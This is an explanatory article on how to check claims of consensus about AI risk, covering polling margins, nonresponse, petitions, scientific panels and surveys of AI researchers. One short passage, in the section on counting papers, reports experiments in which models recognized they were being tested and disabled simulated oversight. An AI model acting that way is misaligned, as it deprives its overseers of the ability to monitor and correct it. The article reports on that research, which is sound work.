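# Testing claims of public or expert consensus on AI risk and safety measures

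## What a claim of consensus asserts and how it can be checked

A consensus claim is a statement that a named group largely agrees on a proposition, for example that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers agree that AI could cause human extinction. Campaigners, companies and officials often make such claims when debating the dangers of AI. Most voters and legislators cannot settle the technical questions themselves, so they rely heavily on what other people think. Pollsters and social scientists have methods for checking consensus claims, but these work only when the claim is precise enough.

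Many claims of consensus are not specific enough to check. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 call to prohibit AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks, and described "a growing global consensus" that rushing toward it without safeguards could be catastrophic. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the statement, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

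### Four parts of a testable claim

All three leave open who is counted. "The people building AI" could mean a few hundred safety researchers, every engineer at the leading companies, or anyone who has published on machine learning. "Global" is just as vague, since the poll the institute released with the statement covered only the United States.

They also leave open what these people agree on. Coxon's "could" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 50%. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, backed Coxon publicly and put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade, a later deadline than Coxon's. Tegmark's 95% similarly appears to combine everyone in the institute's poll except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, so it includes people with no opinion. In the same poll, 64% said that superintelligence should wait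 for scientific agreement on its safety.

A claim of consensus also depends on how large a share must agree. "Consensus" might mean a bare majority, two thirds or nine in ten, and 64% meets only the lowest of these thresholds.

The remaining question is whether people had thought about the matter before being asked. Respondents often pick an answer on a subject they have never considered, and asking the same people again can help show how settled their answers are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI in February and March 2026 and re-interviewed 1,241 of them that summer. The center's second report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean a perfect match in their relative positions and 0 no relation. It was 0.64 for the expected effect of AI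 on the country and 0.55 for views on new data centers nearby. Some of that movement was real change, since opposition to data centers rose by about 12 points between the waves. Even people's reports of how often they used AI, which concern behavior rather than opinion, correlated at only 0.66. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect barely moved, from 41.9% to 39.5%, although individuals changed their answers in both directions.

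A claim of consensus can be tested once its maker specifies all four parts, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The panel had 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. They rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable each kind of actor (developers, users, governments and so on) was to each of 24 defined risks, and how responsible it was for addressing each risk. These ratings counted as consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, which gave people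 time to think, and 214 finished all of them.

A rule like that is useful because items can fail it. Of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The wording of the propositions matters too. "Catastrophic" harm in this study covers a financial loss above $100 billion as well as a million deaths, so quoting its figures for catastrophe as estimates of extinction changes the claim.

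### Three uses of the word

People use "consensus" to describe what others think, as evidence that those views are true, or to mean the consent that makes a policy legitimate. Hardin's announcement contains all three uses. The "growing global consensus" describes opinion. The statement itself would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", where scientists' agreement is used in place of proof of safety, and "strong public buy-in", which is consent.

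A survey can directly test a claim about what people believe, but concluding that the belief is true also requires assuming that their opinions track the facts on that question. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, so counting opinions is not enough to establish it. The process must also be open to qualified scientists and free from outside coercion, which Bommasani concedes needs managing at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that depends heavily on industry money. The proposed model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors reach agreement through debate instead of voting and record their remaining disagreements. Bommasani knew of no established process of this kind for AI policy, but was writing before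 the United Nations formed its scientific panel on AI.

That premise is harder to rely on for forecasts of catastrophe. Some of the risks have no precedent from which to calculate a rate, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction. They chose specialists anyway, because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. Both points seem right. Agreement among specialists on a high probability is some evidence about the danger, but much better evidence of what specialists believe.

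A poll shows public consent to a policy only if the people asked are the people the policy would bind, the question described the policy and its costs, and respondents formed their views freely. A poll of Americans is not evidence of consent in other countries. Someone who believes that a campaign manufactured the public's distrust of AI can accept every percentage in a poll and still deny that the public has consented.

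### Samples and weights

Even a claim that only reports what people think is hard to test, because nobody can question a whole country. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* describes a probability panel as one recruited by random sampling from a database that includes most of the population, usually residential addresses or telephone numbers. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, mostly found online. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to samples from three panels of each kind, 29,937 interviews in all, and found that the opt-in samples were about half as accurate as the probability-based ones.

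Random selection does not ensure that the people who answer a survey are representative of the country. *Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) describes how the research company SSRS built the Annenberg panel from random addresses. College graduates made up 51.8% of those who completed the first wave, against 35.9% of adult citizens, while people whose education ended with high school made up 15.5%, against 28.9%. Weighting corrects for this. If education were the only mismatch, each college graduate would count as about 0.7 of a person and each person whose education ended with high school as about 1.9. SSRS balanced many characteristics at once, including age, race, region and recalled vote, and trimmed the most extreme weights so that no respondent could sway the totals. After weighting, college graduates made up 37.7% of the sample.

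Opt-in pollsters weight their samples too, often more heavily. *All polls are models now* (2026), an essay on polling methods, places surveys on a spectrum from careful design to heavy modeling. Pew weights even its expensively recruited panel on a dozen variables. Random recruitment still gives weighting a better starting point.

### The margin of error, worked through

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that reflects chance in who was sampled. If 58% of a sample approve of a governor and the margin is 3 points, the figure for all adults probably lies between 55% and 61%. "Probably" conventionally means that 95 samples in 100 would give a result within the margin of the true figure, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association.

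For a simple random sample of *n* people who split evenly on a question, the standard error (the typical chance error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or 0.5/√*n*. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so pollsters calculate the margin of error as 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*, or 0.98/√*n*. The margin is largest for an even split and shrinks as the result approaches 0% or 100%. For the spring Annenberg survey, which had 1,330 respondents, the formula gives 0.98/√1,330 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

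The margin of error in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first *Artificial Intelligence* report (2026) is 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 for a simple random sample of the same size, because the responses are weighted. A respondent who counts double has twice the influence but supplies only one person's information. Pollsters measure this loss with the design effect, which the SSRS methods report calculates as *n* times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. Four people with equal weights give a design effect of 1, while weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 give 4 × 5.5 / 16, or about 1.4. Annenberg's analysts used a different method to estimate the spring survey's design effect, which was 1.68. The margin is multiplied by the square root of that number, about 1.30, and 2.7 × 1.30 gives the reported 3.5. The 1,330 weighted interviews therefore carry as much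 information as about 790 from a simple random sample.

This is why a smaller survey can have a tighter margin of error. The Marquette Law School Poll's *Methodology Statement* (2026) lists 1,001 adults and a margin of 3.4 points, which implies a design effect of only about 1.2.

Readers most often misread subgroup results, which have wider margins of error than the full sample. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Republican majority is 53% of 519 people. If the whole sample's design effect also applies to Republicans, the margin of error is about 5.6 points, so the true share could be just under half.

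### What the margin leaves out

The 3.5 points cover only chance in sampling. Annenberg's survey covers adult citizens, not other residents. People may misread a question or agree with a statement whatever it says. The largest worry is probably nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who do not. AAPOR's guide states that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error, and that opt-in polls have no margin of sampling error at all. Some opt-in polls report a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same in print but rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

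The lower a survey's response rate, the more room for bias. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 92% of the panelists sampled for one August 2026 survey answered it. The rate was 3% after including everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out. The survey's stated margin of error was 1.6 points.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, worked out what follows if a pollster assumes nothing about the people who did not answer. The true share holding a view is the share among those who answer times the response rate, plus the share among those who do not answer times the nonresponse rate. A poll measures every term except the share among those who do not answer. Suppose 3% of people respond and 60% of them hold a view. The true figure could be anything from 1.8%, if no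 nonrespondent shares the view, to 98.8%, if all of them do. When they applied this to a 2024 presidential poll with a response rate of 1.4%, the margin of error rose from 2.5 points to 49.3. More interviews would not have helped. Weighting would not have helped either, because graduates who answer surveys may think differently from graduates who do not.

The worst case is implausible, but it provides a baseline for measuring how much each assumption narrows the margin. If support among nonrespondents is between 30% and 70%, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If their support differs from that of respondents by at most 10 points in a known direction, the margin falls to 5.1 points.

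Elections give a rough idea of which assumptions are reasonable, because polls can be checked against the vote count. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, cites a review in which 55% of polls from the 2020 US election misjudged one candidate's lead by more than their stated margin. That margin describes a single candidate's share, and chance error in a lead is about twice as large, so sampling alone would have put about a third of the polls outside it. Kennedy also describes a proposal, based on more than 4,000 state-level polls, to double the reported margin. That would turn Annenberg's 3.5 points into 7, but a rule based on election polls may not transfer to other surveys. In *Survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the survey researcher Raphael Nishimura objects that small, carefully designed probability surveys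 tend to have less total error than huge opt-in ones, although their stated margins are larger. Surveys of opinion about AI also have no vote count to check them against, so nobody can calculate the right multiplier.

Expert surveys have the same problem, and experts may also take part because they are worried about AI. Saeri et al. invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (about 20%) completed the survey. They also took volunteers through a public form, and they warn that people who volunteer may be more concerned about AI than experts in general.

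### Medians and spread

A report on even a perfect sample can mislead if it gives only the average or median answer. In an invented example, two panels of 100 experts rate a risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme).

| Rating | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |

The claim "the median expert rated the risk 4 out of 5" is true of both panels. In Panel A, 70 people chose 4 and everyone else was within a point of it, so the panel passes the test that Saeri and colleagues used. In Panel B, only 15 people chose 4, and 40 considered the risk negligible.

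Saeri and colleagues found a similar pattern. Typical scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", while the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The study did not apply its consensus threshold to those probability estimates. It reported averages, which can also hide a split. The average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years was 21.5%, but a panel in which four fifths said 5% and one fifth said about 88% would produce nearly the same average. The confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study estimated the average, not the range of expert opinion. It would narrow as the panel grew, whether or not the members agreed with one another.

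## Signed statements and scientific assessments

Surveys ask everyone in a defined group the same questions. Many of the best-known claims about what experts think of AI are based on other sources, usually short signed statements or long reports written jointly by panels of scientists.

### The 2023 and 2025 statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with a list of signers. It reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers, all executives, researchers or engineers working in AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honor) for work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI,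 Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

People with very different views can sign a sentence like that because it contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it sincerely, since even a small chance of losing everyone may be worth a lot of effort to reduce. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". That compares the size of the two dangers, whereas the signers had compared only their priority. The claim that 350 experts think AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons therefore reflects the headline, not the statement they signed.

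The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The first signers Hardin lists are a mixed group: Hinton and Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

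Both organizers said they wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that people learn that others share a view and that everyone else has learned it too. That is a reasonable purpose for a petition, but it is different from measuring how common the view is.

### Who would certify the two conditions

The 2025 text does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or by what measure. A government that wrote it into law would have to decide which scientists count, how large a majority is "broad", and how low the risk must fall before a project counts as safe. Those choices would determine whether and when the prohibition ended. If the law required agreement from nine in ten members of a specialist panel, and a fifth of specialists thought catastrophe likely whatever the safeguards, the prohibition would probably never end. If the companies could choose the specialists,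 it might end quickly. The government would also have to define "strong public buy-in", including which countries' publics must agree.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger thezvi, covers the argument over the statement. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said he would have stayed silent about a text that simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He was worried by the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. According to thezvi, critics like Ball also feared that enforcement would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement. One reader of the post asked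 whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions.

Tegmark's comparison to child labor bans is a good defense of the statement as a declaration of values, which is also how thezvi, who signed it, reads it. The comparison helps less with the conditions for lifting the ban, because a ban on child labor does not end when experts agree, so nobody has to decide whether they do. Thezvi also doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and expects that developers could at best reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If so, the scientists would have to agree on what level is acceptable, which is only partly a scientific question.

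### What a signature count shows

A signature shows that a named person endorses a text, or is at least willing to be seen endorsing it. This is enough to refute some claims, such as the claim that no serious AI scientist worries about extinction, which became untenable in May 2023 when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI.

The number of signatures on a statement does not show what share of a field agrees with it, because outsiders do not know how many people the organizers asked or how many declined. If 300 researchers in a field of 10,000 sign, the share that agrees could be anything from 3% to 100% by the worst-case reasoning that Dominitz and Manski applied to polls, since the other 9,700 may have refused, missed the email or never received one. Publishing the number of refusals would help, but organizers tend to approach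 people they expect to agree. Removing that bias would require surveying a random sample of the field.

The count is complete for one very small group, the three winners of that Turing Award. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that one of them, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, did not sign. The other two did, so a majority of the field's most honored scientists signed, but not all of them.

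Whether someone signs a statement is a rough guide to their opinion. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asked labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Thezvi declined to sign it because it seemed deeply flawed, but was happy that it existed. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, signed the 2025 statement although he would have written a different one.

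Who signed also matters. The Center for AI Safety sorted its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which includes Bill Gates, a congressman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Readers who want expert opinion can at least set the second category aside. The 2025 signers include five Nobel laureates, but the four Hardin names besides Hinton are two physicists, an economist and a disarmament campaigner.

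Totals on an open petition mostly reflect publicity. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025. Thezvi counted 32,214 soon afterwards, and the total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. This almost fivefold increase is not evidence of a similar rise in scientific agreement.

### The lawmakers who signed for ControlAI

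Support within a parliament is easier to measure because its total membership is known. ControlAI, a British campaign group, asks UK lawmakers to sign its short *Campaign Statement*, which says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. By early 2026, 112 lawmakers had signed. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign, presented that number in a post as proof that policy experts had been wrong to think extinction too outlandish a subject for politicians. In the same post, he accused much of the AI safety world of avoiding the subject.

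A critic counted 35 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, about 5% of its 650 seats. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic then searched for what five of the 35 had said about AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on other issues, such as deepfakes and the climate impact of data centers. The critic also pointed to a parliamentary motion signed by 33 MPs, and suspected that a few dozen MPs dislike AI in general and will readily sign something against it.

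Alfour replied that the post was meant to show that predictions of failure had been wrong, not to report on the campaign's impact. Alfour also said the critic had overlooked more than 150 briefings and two debates in the House of Lords in January. The critic apologized for forgetting the debates but was unimpressed by them, because the Lords debate several subjects every working day and have little power.

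The two sides were mostly arguing about different claims. The 112 signatures show that some politicians will put their names to warnings about superintelligence. They are poor evidence that Parliament agrees with those warnings, and even weaker evidence that its members care much about the issue. The critic's searches were a crude test of salience, or how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, and five MPs are too few to settle the question.

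Later figures for ControlAI's campaign include a denominator, which most petitions lack. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and split almost equally between the two houses. That would be roughly 7% of the Commons. Of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% went on to sign. This rate covers only those who accepted a meeting, and they were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation. The post comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

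Fewer lawmakers have gone further than signing. In March 2026, eleven MPs backed an amendment that would let ministers order data centers or AI systems shut down in an emergency. Labour MP Alex Sobel has since introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. But as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* pointed out, bills from individual members very rarely become law.

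The lawmakers' text opens by recounting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority. A lawmaker who signs is agreeing that those people said this, so anyone who adds the lawmakers to the scientists as further evidence of the danger is counting the 2023 statement twice.

### Assessments that panels write

Panels have to produce an account of the evidence that all their members can accept, which takes far more work than collecting signatures. The model for such panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. According to Bommasani, governments and organizations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors work in three groups that meet repeatedly, and outside reviewers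 comment on the drafts in several rounds. Government delegates then review the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

IPCC reports use fixed terms to express uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Readers can therefore see how firmly the panel holds each finding, which a list of signatures doesn't show.

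Bommasani reports a criticism that IPCC authors, in looking for common ground, favor expected outcomes with good numerical estimates and may play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel modeled on the IPCC might say the least about the question campaigners most want answered.

Bommasani's 2025 proposal for NeurIPS largely avoids that problem. It consists of low-cost trials: a standing working group that meets all year, a special track for papers that try to build or measure agreement, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The suggested subjects are technical, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to require, and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Published researchers openly disagree on the question of computing power.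 Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided for any of this. He says that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. That seems right for questions of measurement, but it offers little prospect of agreement on the probability of extinction.

The closest existing document on AI's dangers is the annual assessment that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Bommasani classes the series as a synthesis of evidence that can identify existing agreement, not a process for creating it. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views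 of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments behind it.

Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions about future systems: what they will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Identifying these questions is more useful than a vote because it helps researchers see what evidence might change minds. But without an estimate of how many experts hold each view, a reader cannot tell whether the skeptics are a third of the field or a handful.

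Bengio signed both statements and chaired this report. Three of its senior advisers, Hinton, Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, signed the 2025 statement, while another, Arvind Narayanan, is known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology". Their work on the report doesn't show that they agree about extinction. The report's evidence also stops in December 2025, a long time ago in AI, so its judgment that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control applies to last year's systems.

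The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. The United Nations University, in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), called the panel a mechanism for reaching consensus, whereas the UN Innovation Network, in *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, gives its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. The disclaimer in the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the contents as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Because the disclaimer covers the document as a whole, readers cannot tell from it whether a particular warning, such as the one that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, had the support of all members or only most.

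Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has yet to show how it secures its independence, which they regard as the source of its value. This matters for the 2025 statement because a UN panel is an obvious candidate to certify "broad scientific consensus". The panel could record whether scientists agree that a project is safe, but lifting a ban is a policy decision, and the panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

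### Counting papers

Climate researchers have also measured agreement by counting the positions taken in published papers. In the best-known example, from 2013, John Cook and colleagues examined the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or global climate change. About two thirds of the abstracts took no position on whether humans were causing the warming, while 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. Critics have objected to leaving out the abstracts that took none. The usual reply is that papers rarely restate what their field considers settled.

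That reply would not work for AI and extinction. Most machine learning papers also take no position on extinction, possibly because the researchers think the idea is absurd, have never considered it, or regard it as someone else's subject. The papers that do take a position come disproportionately from people worried enough to write about it, so counting them would mainly measure who chose to write.

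Papers on AI risk also contain a different kind of evidence from climate papers. A climate paper can report its own measurements of warming that has already happened, and climate scientists can check their forecasting models against past temperatures. Nobody has built a superintelligence to measure, and a hundred papers that repeat one argument about how it might behave do not provide a hundred observations. People also disagree about which literature to use, because those who build AI systems are not trained to forecast their effects on the world, and no established discipline provides that training.

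Counting would work better for narrower claims about existing models. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models recognized that they were being tested, and others in which models disabled simulated oversight. A reviewer could count how many experiments looked for each behavior and how many found it. The count would go out of date fairly quickly, but it would summarize observations.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

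Even a perfect count does not establish that the agreement is evidence of truth. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based* (2013) that outsiders may treat a consensus as a sign of knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation for it, because people can also agree through luck, shared bias or common interest. Miller cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

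Miller sets three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. The parties must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Varied lines of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. And the people who agree must be socially diverse. To show why diversity is a separate requirement, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, based on several kinds of study, all of which turn out to have been funded by tobacco companies. Although the studies are the same as before, the industry's money now explains the agreement better than the truth of the claim does.

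The 2023 statement does poorly on shared standards. One signer could take "risk of extinction" to mean engineered pandemics and another could take it to mean AI systems that resist human control, and they could assign very different probabilities. Miller illustrates the problem with a 1994 United Nations conference on population. According to one analysis, the delegates reached agreement partly because they could interpret key terms such as "reproductive rights" differently.

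Laboratory findings of deception and of models evading oversight fit the theoretical arguments and give the field more evidence than it had a few years ago. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell whether such behavior would grow into a loss of control. Experts who read the same experiments still disagree about the danger, so they lack the kind of agreement that Miller's test requires.

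Bannon and Rice both signed the 2025 statement, so a single party's interests are unlikely to explain the signatures. But few of the celebrities and politicians who signed can have weighed the technical evidence for themselves, and a person who simply trusts Hinton adds nothing to Hinton's testimony. The diversity that counts is among the people who assess the evidence. Many AI researchers work for companies that profit from the technology, and philanthropists who worry about catastrophe fund much of the research on its dangers, so agreement within either group could reflect who employs or funds its members rather than the evidence.

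The same test would apply to the scientific consensus that the 2025 signers want before anyone builds superintelligence. If nearly all the experts who declared a project safe worked for the company building it or relied on its tests, even broad agreement among them would have the same flaw as the imaginary consensus on passive smoking.

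## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its figures are often the source of claims about how likely "AI researchers" think extinction is. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied.

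In the best-known question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly gave some respondents this version, others a version limited to the next 100 years, and the rest a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Everyone also gave a probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median was 10% on the loss-of-control version and 5% on the other three questions.

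Those answers are inconsistent as one set of beliefs. Any extinction caused by a loss of control over AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower event cannot be more probable. Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the groups should have held similar opinions. Specifying a cause probably made the danger easier to picture.

The wording also covers more than extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying and how much to people permanently losing control of their future, and that there is some evidence the share for everyone dying is small. Reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstates the respondents' answers.

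### The newest round

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings.

The doubling of the median overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 across the three versions combined. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents move up.

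Respondents' estimates vary widely, with the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%, according to *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by Hanania, a political commentator. About three quarters of respondents therefore agree that AI "could" cause such a catastrophe if "could" means a chance of at least 1%, but only about a quarter agree if it means at least 25%. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". One reader replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, which is to try to make the chance far smaller.

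Surveys of AI researchers show majority support for more safety research but not for slower AI development. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, up from 47% in 2016 and 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on similar questions. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

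Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and that nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. Even if those 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be almost 10 points, too wide to distinguish 40% from 34%.

The AI Impacts answers are now two years old, which is a long time in this field. They also probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

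### Whether the questions steer the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that once people grant this assumption, almost any result can support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would drive humanity extinct.

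Grace and her colleagues reply that they asked about extinction in four ways and got similar answers. They add that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Grace also argues that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about it.

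Their reply shows that the result does not depend on one phrase, but it does not fully answer Dietterich. All four questions mention extinction and ask for a probability, so someone who thinks the idea is baseless can only type a very low number or skip the question. His complaint about assuming superhuman machines matters less here, since none of the three versions of the main extinction question includes that assumption.

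Some critics suspect that people who type 5% mean something far smaller. In one experiment, researchers first gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because a person who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right for the median, but the experiment still suggests that many people have no stable number in mind until they are asked for one.

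### The people who did not answer

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, raised another problem, which is that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

The worst-case method that Dominitz and Manski applied to election polls shows how much nonresponse could matter. The 2,778 researchers who replied were about 14% of the 20,000 invited. If half of those who replied gave 5% or more, that half is about 7% of everyone invited. The views of the other 86% are unknown, so the share among all invited researchers could be anything from 7% to 93%. The table shows how assumptions about the nonrespondents narrow the range.

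| Share of nonrespondents who would give 5% or more | Share of all invited researchers |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 7% to 93% |
| Between 30% and 70% | 33% to 67% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 41% to 59% |

The 2024 round had a response rate of about 10%, so the share of everyone invited who would answer at least 10% could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered.

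In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the final page, so few left in protest partway through. Even if those who quit and those who skipped the question had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress," offered payment, and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions, roughly 500 people, left without answering any. Nearly all the nonrespondents therefore never saw a question and cannot have objected to one, although some may have recognized the organizers.

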